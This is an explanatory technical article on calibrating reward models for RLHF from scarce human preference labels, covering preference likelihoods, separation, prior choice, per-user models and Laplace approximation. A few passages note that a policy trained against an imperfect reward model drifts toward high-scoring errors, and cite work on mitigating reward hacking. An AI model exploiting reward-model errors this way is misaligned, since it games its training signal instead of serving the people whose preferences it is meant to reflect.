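# Calibrating reward models from limited human preference data

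## Reward models, preference labels and what calibration means

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a numerical score, with higher scores meant for the responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to choose among the answers that such models produce. They fit the reward model to preference labels, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt one person thought was better. Labels take time and money to collect, so there are often few of them, and a reward model fitted to few labels will be wrong in places. Developers therefore need to know how far to trust the probabilities it produces. A reward model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, across all the pairs where it gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred, people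 should choose that response about 80% of the time.

Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of an online course on the subject that people compare responses, instead of writing ideal ones, because judging is easier than writing. Annotators often answer on a graded scale; the one used for early versions of the chatbot Claude had eight points and no option for a tie. Almost every developer reduces the answer to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training, which loses how strongly the annotator preferred one over the other. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says that much of the first batches is discarded.

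### From language model to score

The usual construction starts from a language model that already exists. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, developers remove the final layer, which would predict the next word, and keep the list of numbers that feeds into it. This list is the embedding, written φ(x, y) for prompt x and response y, and it often comes from the last position in the text. A scalar head then turns the embedding into one score. The simplest head has one weight for each number in the embedding:

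r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

The embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 8,192 in LLaMA 70B. Some developers train only the head and leave the language model unchanged, while others train both together.

The scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the old one. The penalty limits this movement because the reward model is imperfect and the language model can drift towards its mistakes during training. The second use is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one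 with the highest score, without further training. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, including some whose scores are high only because of reward model error.

### The two likelihoods

Write m for the reward margin, the score of response A minus the score of response B. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard assumption in this field, is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) takes the formula from the economics of choice. One way to derive it is to suppose that a person perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever response looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the logistic function.

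With normal errors instead, the result is the probit preference model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( m / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Here Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the errors for the two responses. Simple versions use one fixed value for both. After rescaling, the logistic and normal curves nearly coincide in the middle but differ in the tails. When an annotator picks the response with the much lower score, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the margin under Bradley-Terry and to its square under the probit model, so a careless label can shift a probit fit more than a Bradley-Terry fit.

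Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the labelled pairs. This is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair has a loss of 0.13 when the margin is 2 in favour of the chosen response and 2.13 when it is 2 in favour of the rejected one. With a linear head, training is a logistic regression on the differences φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).

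Both likelihoods assume that a single score can order all the responses. Preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, violate this assumption, and collecting more data doesn't help. In their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain that the model has too few parameters to represent every pattern of preferences. Preferences among n items involve n(n−1)/2 separate probabilities, but the model has only n−1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine parameters.

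### What comparisons leave undetermined

Both formulas depend only on the margin, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and −3 to the score of every response to another leaves each predicted probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves this and concludes that nobody should read a raw score as an absolute measure of value. If an answer to a medical question scores 7 and a response to a request for a poem scores 4, the medical answer is not necessarily better.

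The missing constant does no harm in best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to one prompt, or in the RLHF objective, where it adds the same amount whatever the language model writes. But it can distort estimates of uncertainty, which are often made by training several reward models and taking the spread of their scores. Suppose two models agree on every comparison but differ by 5 points on all responses to some prompt. The standard deviation of the score is then about 3.5, although no preference label could favour one model over the other. For this reason, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, adds a training penalty that pulls scores towards zero. Computing the spread of the margin instead avoids the problem altogether.

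Comparisons alone also can't separate the scale of the reward from the scale of the noise. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying all rewards and all noise levels in the probit model by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged. Large differences in quality judged by inconsistent people can therefore produce the same probabilities as small differences judged by consistent people. Bradley-Terry hides this issue by fixing the size of the noise in advance, so its rewards are measured in units of that noise. The unit matters later because doubling every reward has the same effect in the RLHF objective as halving τ.

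Separating the two scales requires additional data or an assumption from outside the comparisons. Fang and colleagues add two coarse labels per response, recording whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold, and prove that these are enough to recover both the reward and its noise. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which infers one user's weights on several known rewards, requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This fixes the reward's scale, so a separate temperature can describe how consistently the user chooses. The method works only if the responses within pairs differ in enough ways. For example, if both responses in every pair have the same length, the labels provide no information about the weight on length.

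### Two pairs at 0.5

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a formal response and a casual one, each preferred by half of all people. A single reward function for everyone scores the two about equally, so the predicted probability is near 0.5. The right probability is also 0.5 for two answers to a question about Icelandic inheritance law if none of the labels so far covers that subject. Anyone familiar with the law would pick the same answer, but the data doesn't show which one.

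The uncertainty about the formal and casual responses is label noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains no matter how many labels are collected. The uncertainty about the legal answers is epistemic, and a few labels would remove most of it. To distinguish the two, a model needs a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions given the labels. For the formal and casual pair, the posterior is concentrated near a margin of 0. For the legal pair, suppose it puts half its weight on a margin of +4 and half on −4.

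*RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition. With Y equal to 1 if a person picks the first response and 0 otherwise, and θ standing for the unknown reward function,

variance of Y = (variance over θ of the predicted probability) + (average over θ of the label variance)

The total variance is 0.25 for both pairs. In the formal and casual pair, all of it is label noise. In the legal pair, the two candidate reward functions give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, so about 0.23 is epistemic and about 0.02 is label noise. Ten more annotators would split about evenly on the formal and casual pair and be nearly unanimous on the legal pair.

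A reward model that outputs one score per response cannot represent this distinction. Fang and colleagues note that in a Bradley-Terry model, disagreement among annotators appears only as a smaller margin. Many datasets cannot capture the distinction either. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs at least two independent annotators per response to estimate disagreement, but in one of its source datasets a single person labelled most of the comparisons. With one label per pair, any estimate of label noise has to come from similar pairs, so it is only as good as the model's measure of similarity.

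The amount of disagreement varies with the task. In *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for counselling dialogue, three licensed practitioners each judged the same 200 pairs and all agreed on 84%. *PRMB* had already discarded pairs with trivially poor responses, but it also paired a real counsellor's reply with a machine's, which probably makes agreement easier than when both replies are good and machine-written.

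### Calibration of probabilities and of intervals

A reward model's preference probabilities are calibrated if, for every value p, people choose the first response in a share p of the pairs where the model gives that choice probability p. Calibration therefore depends on which people and which pairs are used. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites an argument that the usual calibration error has no proper reference point when annotators genuinely disagree, since no single label is correct. The paper instead proposes comparing the predicted probability with a label drawn at random from the annotators' answers. This suits preference data well because the target is the chance that the next person from a stated population picks the first response.

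Calibration concerns what people choose, which can differ from what is good for them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinicians' judgments of medical answers, concludes that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. A perfectly calibrated model of those preferences would also be a poor proxy.

A model's 90% intervals for reward margins are calibrated if they contain the true margin for 90% of pairs. The true margin can't be observed directly, so outside simulations a direct check needs many labels on the same pair. *RewardUQ* uses a looser requirement that can be tested with ordinary labels. It converts the ends of the reward intervals into lower and upper preference probabilities, and requires people's choices, averaged over pairs with similar bounds, to fall within those bounds. Its intervals have no stated percentage. Their width is a multiple of the estimated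 standard deviation, with the multiplier set to 2 for some methods and 0.5 for another.

A reward model can have calibrated probabilities even when its intervals miss the true margins. Suppose a model's only input is length, and in a set of pairs one response is 100 words longer than the other. People choose the longer response 70% of the time, and the model is calibrated because it predicts 0.70. But in half of these pairs the extra words are useful and 90% of people choose the longer response, while in the other half the extra words are padding and people split evenly. The true margins, in log-odds, are therefore 2.2 and 0. The model's margin is 0.85 for every pair, so an interval from 0.65 to 1.05 would contain neither true margin.

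This model would pass the looser test, because its bounds translate into probabilities of 0.66 and 0.74, and the observed average, 0.70, lies between them. A model whose bounds are always 0 and 1 would also pass. Good average probabilities are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show whether the reward model is likely to be wrong on a particular pair.

### Why few labels break maximum likelihood

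Suppose the reward depends on one feature, such as whether a response cites a source, with weight w. Four annotators each compare a response that has the feature with one that lacks it, and all four choose the one that has it. The likelihood of the labels is σ(w)⁴.

| Weight w | Likelihood of the four labels | Probability for a fifth such pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
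| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.99995 |

When all four annotators choose the cited source, the slope of the log-likelihood is 4(1 − σ(w)), which is positive at every finite w. The fit therefore keeps improving as the weight grows, so no finite weight is best, and the predicted probability tends to 1. Yet if people prefer the cited source 70% of the time, all four annotators will choose it in 24% of such experiments. A prior that makes very large weights improbable removes the divergence, and the Bayesian methods start from such a prior.

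Statisticians call the general condition separation. Complete separation holds when some set of weights gives every chosen response a higher score than its rejected partner. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (Rusch, Sablica and Hornik, 2026) treats it for a wide class of models that includes both the logistic and the probit, so changing the likelihood does not avoid the problem. The paper also shows what software does with the milder, quasi-complete form, in which a set of weights gets no case wrong but leaves some exactly on the boundary. In a survey about trips to a Texas lake, everyone who had paid the annual fee had also visited. The fitting routine stopped after 15 steps with a weight of 15.98 on the fee, a standard error of 603 and a predicted probability of 0.999999 for one fee-payer. The usual 95% interval for that weight would run from about −1,170 to 1,200. The same fit therefore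 produces a far too confident prediction and a useless interval. The weight depends mainly on when the routine stopped. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) explains that a fitted probability of exactly 0 or 1 is a sign of a diverging coefficient and is no evidence that the true probability is so extreme.

Even in the classical setting, where each item has its own free score, estimated probabilities can equal 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. The survey by Fang and colleagues gives the exact condition for finite estimates, which Lester Ford established in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Reward modelling data fall far short of this condition because the items are typically unique prompt-response pairs, as *ResponseRank*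 (2025) observes. A response that appears in only one comparison has either won or lost every comparison it was in, so a free score for it would have no finite estimate. Estimation is possible only because responses share features.

In the simulations of *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on dose-finding trials, separation occurred in 18% of samples of 49 patients, 3.4% of samples of 98 and none of 490. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) found rates that reached more than 30% in simulations with 30 or 60 patients and strong predictors. The models in these simulations have only a handful of coefficients, while a linear reward head on LLaMA 7B has 4,096 weights. With that many weights, any set of up to 4,096 labels is separable, even if the labels are random, provided the feature differences are linearly independent.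 One can then solve for weights that give every chosen response a margin of exactly 1.

Even a large dataset can produce a badly wrong reward model if it has few labels for some comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. With probability 0.27, the annotator prefers the third response in that single comparison. Maximum likelihood then scores it infinitely far above the first, so anyone selecting by score would pick it. Zhu and colleagues connect this to a familiar observation in RLHF, that a reward model's loss on new pairs can get worse after one pass through the training data. Stopping after one pass keeps the weights finite, but the model's confidence then depends partly on the learning rate.

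### How many labels there usually are

General-purpose reward models have the most preference data. *RewardUQ* trains on public collections of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and some of the models it starts from had already been trained on about 26 million. *RightDiff* (2026) pools four public sources into roughly 109,000 pairs covering conversation, mathematics and code. Developers build some pairs automatically, for example by planting bugs in working programs, so not all the labels come from people.

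Preference datasets in specialist domains usually contain hundreds to thousands of comparisons. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) has 6,858 comparisons of websites, after filters that removed ties and required each user to spend at least a minute with the two sites. The medical dataset behind *Preferred, Not Safer* is unusually large, with 26,804 comparisons from more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries.

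For a single person, the number of preference labels falls to tens. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) adapts a reward model to a new user with a few dozen ranked pairs, and *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allows 50 per new user in one of its two datasets. Both methods first learn from many other users, which leaves far less to estimate for the new one. Without that step, fifty labels could not determine thousands of weights. Robots that learn from one person's comparisons of their movements use a similar number of labels.

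## Choosing the prior assumptions

When fifty labels determine thousands of weights, most of a reward model's predictions follow from assumptions that its developer made before reading any label. A Bayesian model makes these assumptions explicit in a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions. In other models, they are implicit in the features, the starting weights or the point at which training stops. The developer chooses a starting reward function and makes assumptions about how large reward margins usually are, how noisy the answers are, which features matter, and whether everyone shares the same reward function. A small dataset may never correct a poor choice, but simple checks can catch several kinds of mistake early.

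### The size of the margins and the noise

Suppose the prior gives the margin of a typical pair a normal distribution with mean 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin beyond 2.2 in either direction means that people choose one of the two responses more than 90% of the time. About 83% of margins lie that far out if the prior standard deviation is 10, and about 3% if it is 1. A standard deviation of 10 therefore assumes that people are nearly unanimous about most pairs, though it may look cautious because it rules out very little.

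A prior predictive check shows what the prior assumptions imply about people's preferences. The developer draws reward functions from the prior, computes their predictions for real pairs of responses, and judges whether people could plausibly choose that way. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to applied statistics, recommends the check because it uses simulations from the model, so analysts can refine a prior without using the data twice.

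| Prior standard deviation of the margin | Pairs with a probability above 90% | Pairs with a probability above 99% | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | under 0.001% | 59% |
| 2 | 27% | 2% | 70% |
| 5 | 66% | 36% | 85% |
| 10 | 83% | 65% | 92% |

The last column also gives the model's probability that, after one person has picked a response, a second person will pick the same one. Before any label, the model predicts 0.5 for every pair in every row, because the prior is symmetric. A single label moves the prediction to 0.92 under the widest prior and to 0.59 under the narrowest.

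Agreement rates are a useful guide to the prior's standard deviation. In *PRMB*, the counselling benchmark, all three practitioners agreed on 84% of pairs, so any two of them agreed on about 89% on average. A standard deviation of about 7 would produce that rate, so a wide prior suits those fairly easy pairs. If two people agree on only 70% of pairs, a standard deviation of 2 is a better choice. The labels can also help set this value through the marginal likelihood.

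Developers usually place the prior on the weights, where the same standard deviation can have very different effects depending on the number of inputs. *Bayesian Workflow* demonstrates this with logistic regressions that have 2, 4 or 15 yes-or-no inputs, each with a weight drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The simulated share of positive outcomes varies widely with 2 inputs but is mostly near 0 or 1 with 15. In preference data, this share stays near one half if the order of the responses is random, so it is more useful to plot the predicted probabilities for individual pairs.

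The effect is much stronger for embeddings. Suppose two responses differ by about 1 in each of the 4,096 numbers of a LLaMA 7B embedding, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1. The margin then has a standard deviation of √4096 = 64, and in 97% of pairs one response gets a probability above 90% of being preferred. To reduce the margin's standard deviation to 2, the developer must give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.03.

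Units matter for the same reason. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) notes that a prior suited to age in years would be wrong for age in months, and recommends standardising inputs first. Its rule of thumb for effect sizes is that a change of 5 in the log-odds moves a probability from 0.01 to 0.5, so changes of 10 should be rare. A normal prior with standard deviation 10 puts 32% of its weight beyond 10 in either direction, while one with standard deviation 5 puts 5% there. The paper prefers distributions with flatter tails than the normal, which allow an occasional large effect.

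The prior standard deviation only describes differences in quality relative to the Bradley-Terry model's fixed noise, so careless answers need a separate assumption. If annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time, the probability of choosing response A becomes 0.1 + 0.8σ(m), which never exceeds 0.9 however large the margin m is. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no such ceiling, so it will be overconfident about easy pairs.

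Once labels are collected, they can be compared with choices simulated from the prior. *Check yourself before you wreck yourself* (2018) does this for discrete choice models, the family that includes Bradley-Terry. It computes a measure such as the log-likelihood for the simulated choices and compares it with the value for the real ones. The paper notes that analysts often choose priors for convenience. The comparison can show how far the outcomes implied by such a prior are from what people chose.

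### Features as a prior

A developer who freezes the language model and trains only a linear head has already chosen much of the prior by choosing the embedding φ. If the weights are independent and each has standard deviation τ, the prior variance of the margin between responses A and B is

Var(m) = τ² × ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the ordinary distance between the two embeddings, so similar embeddings imply similar rewards. (A kernel expresses the same kind of assumption directly, without weights.) Suppose the margin has a standard deviation of 2 for typical pairs, and two answers to an arithmetic question differ in only one digit, so their embeddings are a tenth of the usual distance apart. The margin for that pair then has a standard deviation of 0.2. After one person picks the correct answer, the predicted chance that the next person will also pick it is only 50.5%, although nearly everyone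 would.

Before collecting labels, developers can look for this problem by reading the pairs of answers whose embeddings are closest. If these pairs often contain one good answer and one bad one, a linear head will learn the difference slowly or not at all.

The embedding of a plain language model reflects whatever helps to predict the next word, such as topic and style. Training on preferences reshapes the embedding so that a single direction separates the responses that earlier annotators chose from the ones they rejected. Using these features requires the stronger assumption that the new annotators care about roughly the same things. If they do, the head needs fewer labels. But if the new annotators care about qualities that the earlier ones ignored, those qualities may appear only as small differences in the embedding, and the prior then gives them small margins. Labels are also counted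 twice if the new ones come from a dataset that shaped the features. The model will then fit them better than it would fit fresh labels, and its confidence will be too high.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extracts a smaller set of features from the embedding with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It counts how often each direction is active in chosen and in rejected responses, and keeps the 128 most associated with chosen responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. It then trains a small network on the resulting 256 features, using about 1,000 labelled pairs.

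The smaller model's accuracies on test sets for safety, adversarial prompts and truthfulness were 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6%. The full embedding did equally well or slightly better, with 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%. Random directions reached 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, so careful selection added only one to three points. The smaller model did 0.3 to 1.2 points better than the full embedding when it filtered training data for a language model, which Liu and colleagues attribute to features that change less between human-labelled and machine-generated responses.

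Two details make it hard to get calibrated uncertainty. The same labels are used to select the features and fit the model, so a posterior that treats the features as fixed in advance would be too narrow. The training loss also enforces only a minimum gap between the scores and doesn't define a probability. Replacing it with the Bradley-Terry loss, which does, lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

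### Starting from an existing reward

The prior mean need not be zero. A developer may have a hand-written formula or a pretrained reward model and can centre the prior on that. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, derive the resulting fit for robots that learn from comparisons of their movements. Call the existing reward r₀, and suppose the true reward r has a normal prior with mean r₀ and standard deviation ω. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood of the labels times this prior. Writing r = r₀ + r′, where r′ is a learned correction, and taking logarithms gives

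log posterior = Σ log P(label | r₀ + r′) − r′² / (2ω²) + constant

The MAP estimate maximises this expression. The sum is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with the existing reward added to every score, and the next term penalises large corrections. With no labels, the best correction is zero, so the model returns the existing reward unchanged.

The value of ω determines how quickly labels can correct a mistake in the existing reward. Suppose that reward gives response A a margin of −3, which is a 0.05 probability of being preferred, but every labeler picks A. If the correction to the margin has a prior standard deviation of 1, the fitted probability for A rises to 0.11 after one label, 0.44 after five and 0.64 after ten. If the standard deviation is 3, it rises to 0.61 after one label. A wide prior corrects errors quickly, but it also lets a single careless label override a good reward.

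In their experiments, Cao and colleagues replace the squared penalty with a function that keeps each correction between −1 and 1. In a reward model that gives each response one score, corrections limited this way could change a margin by at most 2. The margin of −3 above could not rise above −1, so the probability for A would stay below 0.27 however many people chose A. Cao and colleagues recognise that a correction of limited size cannot repair an existing reward with a much larger spread and overwhelms one with a much smaller spread, so they rescale large rewards first.

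Their results are strong, though they come mostly from simulated robots, with labels from a script that knows the true reward. On a button-pressing task with 10% of labels wrong, the success rate was 16% without an existing reward and 98.8% with a hand-written one. With 15% wrong, the rates were 2.3% and 46%. When the number of labels per round fell from 50 to 5, the ordinary method's success rate dropped below 60%, while hand-written rewards and rewards written by a language model kept it at 85% or more. Five volunteers also supplied 400 labels for a window-opening task, and the robot again learned faster with an existing reward. The volunteers could see each movement's total reward on the screen, so their judgments were not fully independent of it.

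Keeping the existing reward fixed appears to matter. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a reward learned from demonstrations, success on the button task stalled at 20%. Keeping that reward fixed and adding a correction to it raised success to 100%.

A borrowed reward can have subtler errors than a wrong sign. For a walking task, the language model GPT-5 chose the right terms (speed, upright posture and height) but added them together, whereas the true reward multiplies posture by speed. Under GPT-5's version, a robot that stood still at the right height would receive half of the available reward. In Cao and colleagues' tests, training on existing rewards alone reached at most 60% success, and adding the correction raised this to 100%.

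Even reversing the sign of the hand-written reward left the final success rate at 100%. The correction network receives the existing reward as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. However, the standard schedule for these manipulation tasks uses 5,000 labels, so this result is not evidence that 50 labels could correct for a reversed reward.

A few labels can still reveal that the existing reward's probabilities are wrong. If it gives its preferred response a 95% chance of being chosen in each of 20 unrelated pairs, and those probabilities are right, people should disagree with it about once. Four or more disagreements would occur only 1.6% of the time. A developer who sees four should widen the prior on the correction or find another starting point.

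### Whether people share one reward function

A single reward function treats the even split between the formal and casual responses as label noise. If the model is also given the user's identity, part of that split becomes epistemic uncertainty. Suppose margins on style vary across users with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. By the calculation used for the table above, after one label from a user, the probability that the same user makes the same choice on an equivalent pair is 0.70, while a shared model would still predict 0.5.

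A prior can centre each user's weights on shared values and allow deviations of a chosen size. If the deviations are zero, everyone has the same reward function. Larger deviations let users' reward functions differ more, until one user's labels provide almost no information about other users.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) makes individual models feasible by cutting the number of weights to 20. GPT-4o reads a questionnaire with all its possible answers and proposes 20 features, such as humour, technical jargon or caution. Unlike the selection in *SparseRM*, this step uses no preference labels. A smaller language model then scores every answer on each feature, and each user gets one weight per feature. The method assumes that the list contains everything that matters to the user, but a list of 40 features gave almost the same test accuracy.

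Fitting the weights for eight users took about 7 seconds on a CPU, compared with roughly 50 minutes on a data-centre GPU for full reward models. Scoring the features still needs a GPU, but only once for all users. Thonet and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32 training questions per user, and the 20-feature model performed best at every size. On their chatbot dataset, it kept its accuracy with as few as 16 questions. GPT-4o simulated all the users, which may favour features that GPT-4o proposed.

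Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns the prior from other people's labels. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of two shared reward functions, built on the embedding of a pretrained reward model. Training repeatedly simulates a new user by taking one gradient step from common starting weights on 10% of a user's labels. It then measures the loss on the other 90% and adjusts the starting weights and shared functions to reduce it. For a real new user, the method also takes one or a few steps from the same starting weights. This keeps the user's weights close to the starting weights, which has much the same effect as a narrow prior centred on them.

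| Method | Users | Labels per user | Accuracy | Accuracy of the comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thonet and colleagues | 10 simulated game characters | 64 choices among three | 69.4% | 63.9% (full model for each user) |
| Thonet and colleagues | 8 simulated chatbot users | 50 choices among four | 75.3% | 72.0% (full model for each user) |
| *One Adapts to Any* | People rating chatbot dialogues | about 3 dialogues | 64.9% | 64.2% (one shared model) |
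| *One Adapts to Any* | People rating summaries, after training on 100 pairs per earlier user | 50 pairs | 69.0% | 67.8% (one shared model) |
| *One Adapts to Any* | The same, after training on 150 pairs per earlier user | 50 pairs | 69.5% | 68.2% (one shared model) |

The full models in the first two rows fit 96% and 99.6% of their training choices, so they had mostly memorised those choices. The 20-feature models fit 75% and 81%, which is much closer to their test accuracy.

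The gains over one shared model are about a point, similar to the variation between random splits of the users. Embeddings from a newer version of the pretrained reward model add another 0.3 to 0.6 points. Learning each user's weights without the common starting point gave 63.1% on the chatbot dialogues, worse than using one shared model. With about three dialogues per person, a single reward function is a reasonable assumption for these users.

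A single reward model shared by all users fails badly when the users are designed to disagree. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested small reward models on simulated users. On one dataset, whose users value different qualities in a response, a shared model built on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 49.9%, no better than chance, while Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.6%. On another, where each user is a different mixture of pretrained reward models, the shared model scored 48.8% and Meta Reward Modeling 58.2%. Wang and colleagues suspect that combining a few shared functions, as Meta Reward Modeling does, is too restrictive for complicated preferences. Their own method, which uses a person's labels to adjust weight matrices inside the language model, scored 75.4% on the first dataset and 61.3% on the second.

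These studies of individual users all report accuracy but not calibration. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged but raises a predicted probability of 0.90 to 0.99. This matters for the 20-feature model because its fitting objective doesn't penalize large weights. Eight questions from the game dataset yield 16 comparisons between a chosen and a rejected action, fewer than the 20 weights, so the labels will usually be separable. When they are, fitting can increase the weights without limit. A normal prior on the weights would prevent this with almost no extra work.

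Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model has learned from a person's choices or from something else about them. Wang and colleagues examined reward models that receive a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt. They reversed every label in the prompt to describe a user with the opposite tastes, and 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. With their own method, only 22% did. A linear head with a zero-mean normal prior would reverse every prediction, because reversing the labels reverses the sign of its fitted weights. If the prior is centred on an existing reward, some predictions will stay the same, and their share indicates how much the model still relies on that reward.

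## Fitting a Bayesian reward head with the Laplace approximation

With a normal prior on its weights, a linear reward head has a finite best fit even when every label agrees. That fit is a single set of weights, so it doesn't show how much the predictions would change under other weights that explain the labels almost as well. The Laplace approximation adds this information with little computation. It replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, the most probable set of weights. The more sharply the posterior falls away from that peak, the narrower the normal distribution.

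### Fitting the head

The cheapest version leaves the language model frozen. The developer runs it once over the labelled pairs and stores the difference dᵢ = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected) for each pair i. If every weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

L(w) = Σ log σ(w · dᵢ) − ‖w‖² / (2τ²)

The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m). Writing mᵢ = w · dᵢ for the margin of pair i, the slope of L is therefore

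∇L = Σ (1 − σ(mᵢ)) dᵢ − w / τ²

Each label pushes the weights in the direction dᵢ, with a force equal to the probability that the current weights give to the rejected response. The prior pulls the weights back towards zero. At the MAP weights, ŵ, these forces balance. Differentiating again and reversing the sign gives the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature:

H = Σ σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)) dᵢdᵢᵀ + I / τ²

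Here dᵢdᵢᵀ contains the products of all pairs of entries in dᵢ, and I is the identity matrix. L has a single peak, and Newton's method, which repeatedly adds H⁻¹∇L to the weights, usually reaches it in a few steps. The slope is zero there, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves only

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) − ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

This is the logarithm of a normal density with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹, so inverting H gives the approximate posterior.

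It's easy to use two different priors by accident. Training software often averages the loss over the n labels instead of summing it, and dividing the penalty by n as well keeps the prior the same. *RewardUQ* writes its loss as an average and its Hessian as a sum, but uses the same λ for the prior's strength in both. Taken literally with 1,000 labels and λ = 1, those formulas use a prior variance of 0.001 to fit the weights and 1 to compute the weights' uncertainty.

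A LLaMA 7B embedding has 4,096 numbers, so H has 16.8 million entries and takes up about 67 megabytes. An ordinary computer can invert it in seconds. After that, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), each prediction requires one pass through the network and one multiplication by a matrix of that size.

Computing the Hessian requires the labelled pairs, which developers often lack when they use somebody else's reward model. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work around this by measuring how far the head's weights would have to move before a response's score crossed the average for its prompt. They allow equal movement in every direction, so their measure cannot distinguish a direction in which thousands of labels constrain the weights from one in which none do.

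### The variance of a margin

For a new pair with d = φ(A) − φ(B), the margin w · d is a weighted sum of jointly normal weights. It is therefore normal too, with mean and variance

m = ŵ · d  and  v = dᵀ H⁻¹ d

With no labels, H is I/τ² and v is τ²‖d‖², the prior variance of the margin. With n labels, the same variance can be written as

v = τ²‖d‖² − kᵀ (K + Q⁻¹)⁻¹ k

where K is the n-by-n matrix with entries τ² dᵢ · dⱼ, k has entries τ² dᵢ · d, and Q is diagonal with entries σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)). The subtracted term is the reduction due to the labels. With 50 labels, this form needs the inverse of only a 50-by-50 matrix. It also shows how little 50 labels can cover: if d is perpendicular to all 50 labelled differences, k is zero, v stays at its prior value and m stays at 0.

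*RewardUQ* instead computes a standard deviation for each response's score, u = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), and builds an interval around each score. For the largest plausible margin, it subtracts the bottom of one interval from the top of the other, which amounts to using u_A + u_B as the standard deviation of the margin. But the same uncertain weights produce both scores, so much of the error cancels. The correct variance is

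v = u_A² + u_B² − 2 φ(A)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(B)

Suppose the only feature is the number of cited sources, its weight has a posterior variance of 0.56, and the two responses cite five and four sources. The scores have standard deviations of 3.76 and 3.01. The margin's standard deviation is 0.75, whereas adding the scores' standard deviations gives 6.76 and treating the scores as independent gives 4.81. Adding the standard deviations never underestimates the margin's standard deviation, but assuming independence can. With feature values of 0.5 and −0.5, assuming independence gives 0.53, when the correct value is again 0.75.

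The standard deviation of a single score can stay large even after a million comparisons, because parts of an embedding may reflect the prompt and be the same for both responses. These parts cancel in every dᵢ, so the labels carry no information about their weights, which keep the prior variance τ². This uncertainty corresponds to the undetermined constant for each prompt, discussed earlier.

### Softening the probability

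The plain prediction σ(m) uses only the MAP weights, while the Bayesian prediction averages σ over the posterior distribution of the margin. That average has no exact formula, but replacing the logistic function with a similarly shaped normal cumulative distribution function gives a good approximation.

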